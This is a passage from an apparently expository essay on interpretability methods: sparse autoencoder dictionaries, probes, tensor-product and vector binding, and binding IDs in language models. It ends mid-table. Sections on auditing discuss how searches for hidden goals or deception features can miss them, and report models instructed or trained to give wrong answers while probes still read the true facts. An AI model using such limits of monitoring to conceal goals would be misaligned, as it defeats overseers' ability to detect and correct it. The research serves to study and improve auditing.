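Dorrell appears to disagree with Peng and colleagues about what happens as dictionaries grow. Dorrell shows that feature splitting never has to stop. If one state activates two features, a new feature pointing straight at that state would reconstruct it equally well with less total activity. In the limit, the best dictionary can have one feature for every state in the data.

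Peng and colleagues, writing in October, assume that a model's states are sums of a few "atomic" features drawn from a very large set. They prove that, under this assumption, larger good dictionaries recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common. General features lost in medium-sized dictionaries should then return in large ones, and they found that this happened for the prefix *a*. They also found 114,762 pairs of general and specific features in a dictionary of 131,072, including a chain from food through potatoes to hash browns.

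The two results use different rules for sparsity, which may explain much of the conflict. Dorrell's loss penalizes total activity, so the mixed dog feature always gives a lower loss. Peng and colleagues instead limit how many features can be active on each text and don't penalize their strength. If the limit is one, describing a dog text requires the mixed feature, but if it is two, *animal* and *dog* together describe the text perfectly and mixing them has no benefit.

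Peng and colleagues raised the limit on active features as their dictionaries grew, from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the largest. When they gave the small dictionaries the higher limit too, the general *a* feature no longer disappeared and then returned. So the splitting may have been caused by too low a limit, and larger dictionaries alone may not have fixed it. Either way, a setting chosen by the analyst determined whether the general concept appeared on the list.

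Their other tests suggest that dictionaries are more stable than many researchers had thought. In a dictionary of 4,096 directions, about 70% had a match in each of five larger dictionaries. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. The figure was at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most.

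A match here required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are very unlikely to be that close. But the mixed dog feature in the worked example would also count as a match for the pure dog direction, because their cosine similarity is 0.707. The results therefore support the claim that different dictionaries find related concepts, but are weaker evidence that they find the same ones. They cover only embedding models.

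The label on a feature may not hold for new kinds of text either. Dorrell tested a dictionary for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, by looking for pairs of features that break the optimality condition. Dorrell found no violations among 14 million pairs on the kind of text used to train the dictionary, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One feature responded to islands and beaches in the training text but to nested indentation in code, so a label based on the training text would have been wrong for code.

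### Concepts that are not directions

A sparse autoencoder can describe a concept only with one or more directions, but a model might represent some concepts as curves or surfaces. Suppose a model stores the time on a clock face as a position on a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has four features, pointing at 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock. Three o'clock needs one feature at strength 1. Half past one is midway between the 12 and 3 o'clock features and needs both at strength 0.71, for a total of 1.41. With a feature for every hour, the total for a time midway between two adjacent hours is 1.04.

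Under Dorrell's loss, adding features always lowers the total, so the list of features is never complete. The analyst finds features for "around three o'clock" and "around half past one" but none for the time of day, even though it is a single quantity. A surface needs more features than a curve. If features are spaced like the hour marks on a clock, a circle needs 12 and a sphere about 45.

In Dorrell's experiment with a cross-shaped set of points, training used only four of the dictionary's 30 features, one for each arm. All the points lay on four rays from the centre, whereas the points of a circle lie on infinitely many. The sparsity rule also matters. If two features may be active with no penalty on their strength, the original four describe every time on the circle exactly. The number of features listed may therefore reflect the shape of a concept or the chosen penalty, and need not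 equal the number of concepts.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

So far the dictionaries have mostly been tested on inputs like their training data. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (March 2026), Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues tested whether probes and sparse autoencoders could still read concepts that occurred in new combinations. They point out that under superposition, a linear probe may be unable to read a concept even if the network represents it linearly, by adding its direction. Leaving out constant factors, they calculate that a layer could hold a million concepts, with 100 active at once, in about 920 dimensions if they are read with a suitable nonlinear method, but would need about 20,000 if they are read with a linear one.

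The three overlapping arrows from the first section, set 120 degrees apart, show how a probe can go wrong. Suppose the training data include examples of the first concept with the second, and of the second with the third, but never of the first with the third. The measurements along the arrows are as follows.

| Concepts present | First arrow | Second arrow | Third arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | ½ | ½ | −1 |
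| Second and third | −1 | ½ | ½ |
| First and third (new) | ½ | −1 | ½ |

A probe for the first concept could learn the rule "present if the third measurement is negative". This rule is always right in training, where the first concept is present exactly when the third is absent. On the new combination, the third measurement is ½, so the probe wrongly classifies the first concept as absent. A probe that used the first measurement would have been right, but nothing in the training data favors it.

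Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran larger versions of this test on synthetic data, where they knew every direction. They first gave the true dictionary to an algorithm that finds, separately for each state, the few features that best explain it. Its accuracy on new combinations was about 97%, even with 10,000 concepts, so the information was present and readable. With a dictionary learned by a classical method, the algorithm reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, against 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, the classical method failed to learn a good dictionary. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over linear probes at any size.

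A sparse autoencoder could fail because its directions are wrong or because its quick one-step calculation of the activations is poor. To find the main cause, the researchers kept the directions and replaced the calculation with the slower algorithm. This hardly helped, so the main problem was the directions. More training data did not close the gap either.

On a real model, Gemma-2-2B, the classical dictionary averaged 95.8% on eight text-classification tasks, the linear probe 95.6% and the sparse autoencoder 94.6%. These tasks involved no new combinations, so the evidence for that failure comes entirely from synthetic data. The ranking is consistent with the failure, but the differences are small.

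### Planting concepts and searching for them

If auditors search a model's dictionary for a dangerous concept or hidden goal and find nothing, the weight of that result depends on how often the method finds such things when they are there. The most direct way to measure this is to plant one in a model and search for it.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, did this in September with synthetic data. The planted concepts were 256 random directions in a 64-dimensional space, and about eight or fewer were active at a time. In some versions, half or all of the concepts were in pairs like *animal* and *dog*, where the second never occurred without the first. A planted concept counted as found if some feature matched its direction with a cosine of at least 0.95 and had not already been matched to another concept.

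None of 200 sparse autoencoders found all 256 concepts. In the best of ten settings, they found an average of 3.6% of them. Yet they reconstructed the data almost perfectly, by using 10 to 28 times the true proportion of active features. Doubling the training time made almost no difference in the one setting where Plascencia tried it. None of another 3,300 autoencoders, trained with a faster procedure, found all the concepts either, although a third of them had too few features to do so.

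The autoencoders also did not merge the paired concepts as theory predicts an optimal dictionary would. The prediction comes from a simpler two-concept case, so this result doesn't refute it, but it suggests that trained dictionaries can differ from optimal ones in ways Dorrell's account doesn't cover.

Plascencia's task was only just solvable, according to a threshold found by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. Recovery starts to succeed when the ratio of dimensions to concepts exceeds about 2ρ ln(1/ρ), where ρ is the proportion of concepts active at once. With eight of 256 concepts active, the threshold is 0.22, and Plascencia's ratio was 64/256 = 0.25. Plascencia tested only the plain design with a penalty on total activity, and does not claim that recovery is impossible. The planted concepts were directions in artificial data, which are much simpler than a goal in a language model. The firmest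 result is that accurate reconstruction does not show that a dictionary has found the right concepts.

### What an empty search shows

How much an empty search should change an auditor's mind depends on the method's detection rate. Suppose the auditor thinks a concept is equally likely to be present or absent, and the method never raises a false alarm. An empty search then lowers the probability that the concept is present from 50% to 17% if the method finds 80% of the concepts that are present, but only to 49% if it finds 3.6%. A real auditor would probably notice matches looser than Plascencia's, so 3.6% is too pessimistic as a general estimate, but without a measured rate the auditor can't calculate how far an empty search should lower the probability.

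The rate is likely to be lowest for rare concepts, which may be the ones that matter most in an audit. The theorem of Peng and colleagues guarantees recovery of an atom only if it is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all the atoms ranked beyond the dictionary's size. If frequency falls with the square of an atom's rank, and the unknown constant in the theorem is 1, a dictionary of 10,000 features is guaranteed to recover only about the 100 most common atoms. A dictionary of a million features is guaranteed to recover about 1,000. Dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the guaranteed number in simulations, but the theorem would not guarantee recovery of a goal that affects a model's behaviour once in a million conversations.

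A concept can also be missing from a dictionary that is working as designed. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary can leave a concept in the reconstruction error if the concept varies widely even when each of the features is off. Because of absorption, an auditor might also find a feature for deception, see that it does not activate on some suspicious text, and not realise that a narrower feature activates instead in exactly those cases.

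If auditors can name the concept, they can collect examples and train a probe for it without using the dictionary. Finding nothing with both methods is better evidence that the concept is absent than finding nothing with the dictionary alone, provided the probe's examples include the combinations in which the concept might occur. Auditors can't collect examples of a goal that nobody has thought of, but they could still plant other concepts of similar rarity in the same model and report how many the search recovered.

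The same reasoning applies to Ramsey and colleagues. They saw no separate representations in Network A's weights and asked critics for a serious reason to expect any. But they had not shown that their method would have revealed such representations if they existed.

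## How binding can hide the things it combines

The searches described so far look for one concept at a time. In an example from Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), a network that represents a duck sitting on a capybara must also record which animal is on top. How it does this can change where an observer has to look for the duck. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, they survey ways of binding vectors together and consider how each would affect a search for features.

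Undoing a binding requires a key, meaning extra information such as a matrix or the vector for a role. Networks can bind in several ways, which differ in what an observer can learn from the activations without the key.

### Adding vectors

If a network represents *duck* as (1, 0) and *capybara* as (0, 1) and combines them by adding, it gets (1, 1) whichever animal is on top. This is the binding problem again, and no key could restore the order, because adding the vectors discards it. The other methods below keep the order, though not always where an observer would look for it.

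The same loss can occur when a network adds two scenes together, even if it marks each animal's position correctly. A duck on a capybara and a goose on a pig give *duck on top*, *capybara beneath*, *goose on top* and *pig beneath*, but so do a duck on a pig and a goose on a capybara. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) makes this point with pairs of letters, and describes codes that avoid the problem by defining a position by its neighbour. With such a code, the network records *duck above a capybara* and *goose above a pig*, which fit only the first arrangement. These codes need a separate position for every possible neighbour.

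### Adding with a matrix

To keep the order, a network can transform one vector before adding it:

*r* = *x* + *Ay*,

where *x* is the animal on top, *y* is the animal beneath and *A* is a fixed matrix. Take four units, with *duck* as (1, 0, 0, 0) and *capybara* as (0, 1, 0, 0). Let *A* move activity from the first unit to the third and from the second to the fourth.

| Scene | State | Reading of a duck probe on the first unit |
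|---|---|---|
| Duck on capybara | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Capybara on duck | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Duck on duck | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |

The probe misses every duck that is underneath. Those ducks activate the third unit, so the two concepts now take up four features.

An observer who knows *A* and the direction for a duck on top can multiply that direction by *A* to find the direction for a duck beneath. An observer without *A* could still train a second probe on labelled examples of ducks beneath, and a good dictionary would find all four features. But this observer would not know that two of the four features represent the same animal.

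In this example each position has its own units, but positions can also share them. If there are only two units and *A* rotates vectors by 45 degrees, a duck on a capybara gives (0.29, 0.71) and a capybara on a duck gives (0.71, 1.71). The two states differ, so the network can still distinguish the scenes. But a probe along the original duck direction gives 0.29 when the duck is on top and 0.71 when it is beneath, so a higher reading would be misleading as a sign that the duck is on top.

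With many dimensions and a random matrix, the directions for the two positions are nearly at right angles, so they interfere much less. There are still twice as many features to keep apart, and longer lists make the crowding worse, since *m* concepts give 2*m* features for pairs and 3*m* for triples. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates "echo features". Trees can multiply them further. If a network represents each parent by applying one matrix to its left child and another to its right child, then after three levels a concept can appear in eight places at the bottom of the tree, with a different direction in each.

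Wattenberg and Viégas suspect that language models do something similar because of attention, the mechanism that carries information from one token to another. Attention multiplies what it copies by a matrix and adds the result to the receiving token's vector. *Attention as Binding* (2025) also interprets attention as a soft form of binding. The match is loose because a model's attention matrices usually preserve only part of the vector they copy, the copies may not be nearly at right angles to the originals, and the model also applies nonlinear steps.

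Echo features remain a conjecture, as Wattenberg and Viégas say. They propose looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up many seemingly redundant features. In a space of *n* dimensions, some matrix always sends *n* linearly independent features to any *n* targets, so a perfect fit to that many pairs proves nothing. A convincing test would fit the matrix to some pairs and check whether it predicts the others. Nobody seems to have published this test on a language model as of early December 2026.

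### Why a good predictor can be a poor control

If echo features exist, a direction that predicts a model's behaviour well may work poorly for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate this with a layer that adds information about the previous word to the current word's vector. If *v* is the direction for toxic content, toxicity in the current word appears along *v*, and toxicity in the previous word appears along *Av*.

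Suppose researchers train a probe only on the last word of each prompt, which is usually something harmless like "the". The probe will learn to read *Av*, and it will detect toxicity correctly. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's tendency to continue with something toxic is 0.9 times the reading along *v* plus 0.1 times the reading along *Av*. When both readings are 1, removing *Av* reduces this tendency only from 1 to 0.9, whereas removing *v* reduces it to 0.1, so the probe has found the copy of the toxicity information that affects the output less.

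Several studies have reported that the vector that best predicts a model's behaviour differs from the one that best steers it. That fits the conjecture, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a probe has picked up something that correlates with the behaviour but that the model doesn't use. One can distinguish the two explanations by testing whether *Av* represents toxicity at the previous word specifically, and whether *A* also maps other concepts to their copies. Both should be true if *Av* is an echo, but neither has to be if it is only a correlate.

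*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) examines a related problem in controlling a model's behavior. It removes or keeps different sets of a sparse autoencoder's features and tests whether their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. This could show that two toxicity features have to be changed together, but not that one is a copy of the other.

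### Multiplying instead of adding

Smolensky's method multiplies the vector for a thing in a structure, which he calls a filler, by the vector for its position, which he calls a role. The network has a grid of binding units, one for each pair of a filler unit and a role unit, and each binding unit's activity is the product of those two units' activities. The network then adds the patterns of activity on the grid for all the fillers in the structure.

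If each animal and each position has its own unit, the grid is easy to read, with one unit for *duck on top*, another for *duck beneath*, and so on. If the positions instead share two units, with *top* as (1, 1) and *beneath* as (1, −1), and each animal keeps its own unit, the rows of the grid are as follows.

| Scene | Duck row | Capybara row |
|---|---|---|
| Duck on capybara | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Capybara on duck | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

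No unit stands for *duck on top* any more. The first unit in each row is active in both scenes, and only the signs in the second column differ.

The network finds what is on top by multiplying each row by the role vector for *top*, entry by entry, and adding up the products in each row. For a duck on a capybara, the duck row gives 1 + 1 = 2 and the capybara row gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the answer is the duck, at twice its original strength. Smolensky calls this unbinding.

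It works this cleanly because the two role vectors are at right angles. Suppose *top* is (1, 0) and *beneath* is (0.6, 0.8) instead. A duck on a capybara then gives the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by *top* returns 1 for the duck but also 0.6 for the capybara. Smolensky proves that this intrusion equals the cosine of the angle between the two roles, times the ratio of their lengths. He also proves that a network can eliminate it as long as no role in use is a weighted sum of the others. Here the network should multiply by (1, −0.75), which gives 1 for the duck and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the capybara. But that vector depends on both roles, so an observer who knows only the vector for *top* can't calculate it.

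Smolensky also points out that if every unit's activity is just a weighted sum of its neighbours' activities, a network with a unit for each combination can behave in exactly the same way as one with fully distributed roles and fillers, with a few qualifications. A change of coordinates turns one into the other. The first network is legible because of the coordinates chosen, and that choice doesn't affect what the network does. However, damage to a few units would affect the two networks differently, as would the usual kinds of learning. The equivalence fails once units are nonlinear, as they are in modern networks.

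### From a thousand features to a million

Wattenberg and Viégas also consider a network that multiplies the two animals' vectors together instead of binding each animal to a role. Rows now stand for the animal on top and columns for the animal beneath, so a duck on a capybara activates the cell where the duck row meets the capybara column. A capybara on a duck activates a different cell.

With *m* animals there are *m*² cells, or a million for a thousand animals. Adding with a matrix would take only 2,000 features. If all the animals are equally common and appear independently, the duck is on top in one scene in a thousand, but on top of the capybara in only one in a million. Learning a dictionary with a feature for every combination would therefore take a huge amount of data. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring" and "architecture", which may each be common enough to find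 even if "inspiring architecture" is not. They call features missed in this way "dark matter".

A linear probe can still detect the duck. It can give every unit in the duck row a weight of 1 and every other unit a weight of 0, so that the total is 1 whenever the duck is on top, whatever is beneath it. The probe can learn this rule from scenes that show only some of the possible pairs if its training favours equal weights. The growth in the number of features is mainly a problem for someone who reads them one at a time.

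Wattenberg and Viégas see a possible sign of such combinations in a list of features that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023. The list had one feature for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. I don't think this is much evidence for multiplication, because a sparse autoencoder can split or absorb a general concept even when the model stores it as a plain direction.

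In 2024, Wattenberg and Viégas could cite only mixed results, but later work gives better evidence that trained networks can combine concepts by multiplication. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) tried to predict the vectors that models give to two-object scenes from the objects' properties. Formulas that multiplied the properties predicted the vectors better than one that only added them, especially when there were many possible objects. The models that these formulas described well were also the ones that coped with new combinations. This is a correlation, and it comes from models that summarise a whole scene in one vector.

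Wattenberg and Viégas also hoped that researchers could factor a long list of combinations back into its parts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) does this for OthelloGPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The board has 64 squares and the discs have two colours, so a separate direction for each combination would make 128 directions. The probes instead learn a vector for each square, a vector for each colour and one shared way of reading the network's state as a grid of bindings, which together recover the board. A list of 128 separate directions would be correct, but it would not show that "black on this square" and "black on that square" have something in common.

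### A product that resembles neither part

Smolensky's grid grows quickly, so binding two vectors of 1,000 numbers takes a million units. Vector symbolic architectures avoid this by compressing the result back to the original size. In one simple version, every entry is 1 or −1, and the network multiplies entries in the same position.

Let *duck* be *x* = (1, 1, −1, −1) and *on top* be *y* = (1, −1, 1, −1). Their product is

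*r* = (1, −1, −1, 1).

To compare two such vectors, one multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. This gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 for *r* and *x*, and 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 for *r* and *y*. By this measure *r* is no more similar to the duck than an unrelated vector would be, so a probe along the duck direction does not detect it. The duck vector can still be recovered exactly, because multiplying *r* by *y* entry by entry gives (1, 1, −1, −1).

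Without a key, an observer can learn almost nothing from a single state like this, because for every guess at *y* there is some *x* that would produce *r*. But a list of the vectors that the network uses for its concepts would be enough to find *x* and *y*. There are about 10^301 possible vectors with 1,000 such entries. If the network uses only a thousand of them, the observer can multiply *r* by each in turn, and a wrong guess will almost never produce another vector on the list.

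Even an observer without the list can learn something by comparing many states. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) notes that if *oval* resembles *circle*, then *red oval* resembles *red circle* to a similar degree. In this version the degree is exactly the same, because at each entry, multiplying by the shared vector either flips the sign in both vectors or leaves both unchanged. So if ducks and geese have similar vectors, a duck on top and a goose on top also have similar vectors. The observer could see that the states fall into families without knowing what any of them represents.

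Multiplying the vectors for two animals gives the same result in either order, so the product doesn't show which animal is on top. Multiplying any vector by itself gives all 1s, so a duck on a duck would look the same as a capybara on a capybara. Wattenberg and Viégas describe an equivalent method for vectors of zeros and ones that solves both problems by first shuffling the entries of one vector in a fixed way. The shuffle then becomes part of the key. They add that such codes need extremely large vectors to work well.

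*Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) uses this kind of algebra to decode the internal states of several language models. Its results support using the algebra to describe what the states contain, but they don't show that the models themselves bind concepts by multiplying them, because a probe can translate a state into a code that the model never uses.

### Binding by timing

All the methods above change the vector that represents the duck. Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde avoided this by using one node for each thing and one for each role, and marking each pair by making its two nodes fire in synchrony. Evans and Collins also suggest synchronised firing for temporary bindings.

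Mani and Shastri (1991), in *Combining a Connectionist Type Hierarchy with a Connectionist Rule-Based Reasoner*, explain the method with the question "Can Mary sell Book1?" The nodes fire in a repeating cycle, with *Mary* and *seller* firing together at one point and *Book1* and *thing sold* at another. Connections that encode the rule "owners can sell what they own" pass the pulses on, so that *owner* starts to fire in time with *Mary*, and *thing owned* with *Book1*. Another rule says that people own what someone gives them, so *recipient* also starts to fire with *Mary*, and *gift* with *Book1*. The network also has a node for the stored fact that John gave Mary Book1. The pulses match the arrangement in that fact, so its node sends back the answer yes. A node for the fact that Mary owns Ball1 stays off.

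An observer could label every node in this network and still misread it. At the start, "Can Mary sell Book1?" and "Can Book1 sell Mary?" activate the same four nodes over a full cycle, so a list of active nodes doesn't show who is selling what. The timing of the pulses does, and a recording fine enough to separate them shows both pairs without a matrix or role vector. The duck itself was hard to find in the ±1 product, whereas here an observer can see every node and miss only the pairing.

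The method's limits also affect what a concept node can be. The network can keep apart only as many things as there are pulses that fit in a cycle, so a 25-millisecond cycle with 5-millisecond pulses would allow five. One node also can't fire in time with two different things, but the network may have to treat both Tweety the canary and Sylvester the cat as animals to work out that Tweety is scared of Sylvester. Mani and Shastri therefore give each concept a cluster with several copies of its node, so that each copy can follow a different individual. The network still has a separate part for *animal*, but an observer has to check which copy is active and when.

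### Are the parts really there?

Long before anyone searched language models for features, philosophers disputed whether Smolensky's grids contain the things they combine. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, so that, for example, people who can think that Jack loves Jill can also think that Jill loves Jack. They explained this by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that can be rearranged. Smolensky's work on tensor products began as a response to them.

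Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that a tensor product doesn't have parts in the required sense. They called one expression a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened" (quoted in Aydede, *Language of Thought*, 1997). The word "Jack" meets this condition because it occurs whenever the sentence "Jack loves Jill" does, but a vector for Jack need not occur anywhere in the vector for the whole thought. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that if the parts are absent, they can't cause anything.

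The duck and capybara example shows why this doesn't follow. In the grid with *top* as (1, 1) and *beneath* as (1, −1), reversing the sign of the second column turns a duck on a capybara into a capybara on a duck. The same fixed connections would swap the positions of any other two animals. The operation depends on the structure of the scene, since it changes the animals' positions but not the animals themselves, yet the network never extracts a duck or a capybara. Aydede notes that Fodor and McLaughlin gave little argument for their causal claim beyond asking how else structure could have an effect, and this example shows one way it could.

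Smolensky's own defence was that the same state can be described at two levels. In a 1992 paper, he wrote that mental representations are distributed patterns of activity when analysed at the lower level and symbolic structures at the higher one. On this view, *duck* and *top* are real parts of the state at the higher level, while the activities of individual units at the lower level cause what the network does.

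Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that one can split a vector into parts in many ways. For example, the grid for a duck on a capybara, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), is the duck bound to (1, 1) plus the capybara bound to (1, −1). The same grid is also the filler (1, 1), an even mixture of duck and capybara, bound to the role (1, 0), plus the filler (1, −1) bound to the role (0, 1). The four numbers are the same either way, so they give no basis for preferring one split to the other.

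Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that the network's wiring determines which split is right, because the network is built to unbind with some vectors and not others. A classical system also relies on its wiring, since something in it must treat "Jack loves Jill" as three words separated by spaces and not as "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". I find this convincing about the network, but it means that an observer who records only the state can't tell which reading is right. The evidence has to come from the connections that use the state.

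Fodor and McLaughlin's remaining objection was that Smolensky's approach doesn't explain why minds are systematic. They granted that he could wire a network so that it could represent Jill loving Jack whenever it could represent Jack loving Jill. But he could as easily link one of those thoughts to an unrelated one. Guarini answers that this is true of neural networks in general but not of tensor product networks, which can form every combination of the fillers and roles they have. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why minds would have developed this kind of network.

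The argument went on for years. *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (McLaughlin, 1997) only partly answered a 67-page reply from Smolensky, and *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (Fodor, 1997) had the subtitle "Why Smolensky's Solution Still Doesn't Work". Aydede thought both sides cared too much about whether the parts are literally present. He argued that a system has a language of thought if its representations have a structure and its processes respond to that structure, however it stores the parts.

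### When labels can replace the key

An observer may be able to find a key without knowing that there is one. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) assumes that a model's state is a compressed version of Smolensky's grid and works out how to read the filler of one role. The method undoes the compression, unbinds with the vector for that role, and then compares the result with each possible filler. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single linear probe. Researchers who train an ordinary probe on labelled examples of "what is on top" could therefore arrive at the same weights without knowing about roles or tensor products.

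Labels don't help if the probe is of the wrong kind. In the ±1 example, let −*y* stand for *beneath*, and suppose each scene contains one animal, either a duck or a goose. A duck gives *r* on top and −*r* beneath. If the goose's vector is (1, 1, 1, 1), a goose gives *s* = (1, −1, 1, −1) on top and −*s* beneath.

No linear probe can pick out the ducks in both positions, however many labelled examples it gets, because the two duck states add up to the same total as the two goose states. The same problem arose for the unit that had to switch on for a red circle or a blue square but not for a red square or a blue circle. Squaring the measurement along *r* separates the ducks from the geese, since it gives 16 for a duck in either position and 0 for a goose.

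A linear probe can still find ducks if every duck in its training data is on top. It would pass its tests but give the wrong answer for a duck beneath, where the measurement changes from 4 to −4. So whether a concept is hidden depends on the method of reading and on what the reader knows about the binding. But no method can recover information that the network has lost, like the order of the animals in a plain sum.

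## How language models bind entities to attributes

Language models routinely answer questions about who lives where, so their activations must record which person goes with which place. A simple sum of the vectors for everyone and everything in the text would lose this information. Since 2023, researchers have learned a good deal about how models keep track of these pairs, mostly through interventions.

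### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) told models, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of the two lives in.

They proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with the same binding ID, in effect a tag for "first pair" or "second pair". The vector at the token for an attribute *a* in pair *k* would then be

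*f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*),

where *f*(*a*) represents the attribute and *b*(*k*) the ID. Vectors for entities have the same form, with their own versions of *f* and *b*. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose ID matches his.

Suppose the first two of four units represent the country, with France as (1, 0) and Thailand as (0, 1), and the other two represent the ID in the same way. France with Alice's ID is then (1, 0, 1, 0), and Thailand with Bob's ID is (0, 1, 0, 1). Swapping the IDs gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for France and (0, 1, 1, 0) for Thailand, which puts Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. A probe for France on the first unit of the France vector reads 1 before and after the swap. This kind of binding leaves a concept as easy to read as before, unlike the multiplied codes in which a probe along the duck direction found nothing.

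Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea by making such swaps in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. They averaged the difference between the second and first countries' vectors over 500 samples, so the particular countries cancelled out and only the difference between the IDs remained. They added this average to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, and did the same for people. The table gives the model's accuracy, always measured against the original text.

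| Change | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A model that had merely lost the pairing would score about 0.5, since there were two countries to choose from. Scores near zero mean that it consistently chose the other person's country. Accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above with random vectors of the same length. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the IDs to answer the question.

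Mixtures of two ID vectors often work as IDs too, so the IDs are not a fixed list of symbols. However, the model confuses two pairs if their IDs are too close together. The vectors also transfer between tasks. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with IDs taken from elsewhere. Accuracy was 0.88 with IDs from the same task, 0.80 with IDs from a task about fruit and 0.71 with IDs from one about coloured shapes, where chance is 0.33. It was only 0.47 with IDs from a task whose attributes are several tokens long.

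Feng and Steinhardt found that every sufficiently large model in the two families they examined used binding IDs, and that the swaps worked better in larger models. On one question-answering task, however, the model relied on a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

### Reading whole propositions

If binding IDs record which attributes belong to which entities, an observer should also be able to use them. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) combined ordinary concept probes with a measure of how closely the IDs at two tokens match.

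In the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", concept probes for names and occupations detect *Greg*, *nurse*, *Laura* and *physicist*, each at its own token. They would detect the same four concepts if Greg were the physicist and Laura the nurse, so the list of concepts doesn't show who has which job. Word order would help an observer match them here, but in "Greg and Laura work as a nurse and a physicist", pairing each occupation with the nearest name would wrongly make Laura the nurse.

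The IDs supply the missing pairing. The binding subspace is the part of activation space that holds them. Suppose it has two dimensions and the four tokens have the coordinates below. Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products gives a score for each possible pair.

| | *nurse* (0.9, 0) | *physicist* (0, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| *Greg* (1, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| *Laura* (0.1, 1) | 0.09 | 0.90 |

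The propositional probe gives each occupation to the name with the higher score, and reports WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

To find the binding subspace, Feng and colleagues first erased the pairing by moving the IDs of both people to their midpoint, and did the same for the attributes. This left the model at chance, with an average probability of 0.5 for the correct answer. They then considered shifting one person's vector by *x* and the matching attribute's by *y*, with opposite shifts for the other pair. If *x* and *y* were single numbers, the probability might be 0.5 + 0.4*xy*. Shifting only the person leaves it at 0.5, shifting both by 1 raises it to 0.9, and shifting them by 1 and −1 lowers it to 0.1. The coefficient 0.4 measures how strongly the two shifts jointly affect the probability. Computing such coefficients for all pairs of directions gives a matrix, from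 which they kept the 50 strongest of 5,120 dimensions.

Each of their test texts gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, which makes six propositions. They built the probes using simple templates only. Another language model then rewrote the templates as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish. The table compares the probes with asking the model, Tulu-2-13B, about each fact. "All correct" is the share of texts for which a method returned exactly the right six propositions. "Overlap" is the number of propositions in both the returned set and the true set, divided by the number in either.

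| Text | All correct: probes | All correct: asking | Overlap: probes | Overlap: asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Much of the shortfall on stories comes from errors in the concept probes. The probes for names, foods, countries and occupations were right on 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of the stories, respectively. If their errors were independent, all four would be right on about 68% of stories, so even perfect binding could not have raised the score from 0.55 to much above 0.68.

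The binding subspace is nevertheless essential. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with a random one of the same size, the probes got no template text entirely right and the overlap fell to 0.33. Assigning all six attributes to the same person would give the same score, since three of the six propositions would be right and the predicted and correct sets would together contain nine different propositions.

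The probes were most useful when the model's answers were wrong. After the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers were fully correct on 7% of template texts, while the probes' results were fully correct on 98%. In another test, the researchers trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly. The overlap between its answers and the correct pairs fell to zero, but the probes' overlap was still 0.68. The correct pairs were therefore still readable in the model even though they were missing from its answers. In a third test, on gender stereotypes about occupations, the probes were less biased than the answers but still biased, which suggests that a stereotype can affect the binding itself.

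Swapping IDs within the subspace worked for texts with three people, but the matching scores did not clearly distinguish the second person from the third. Feng and colleagues concluded that their method may be too noisy for such texts.

### Three ways to retrieve an answer

Experiments with longer lists also show that models use more than one kind of binding information. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to twenty groups of entities. They ran a model on two texts and copied its activations at the last token of one text into its run on the other.

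| Order | Receiving text | Source text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

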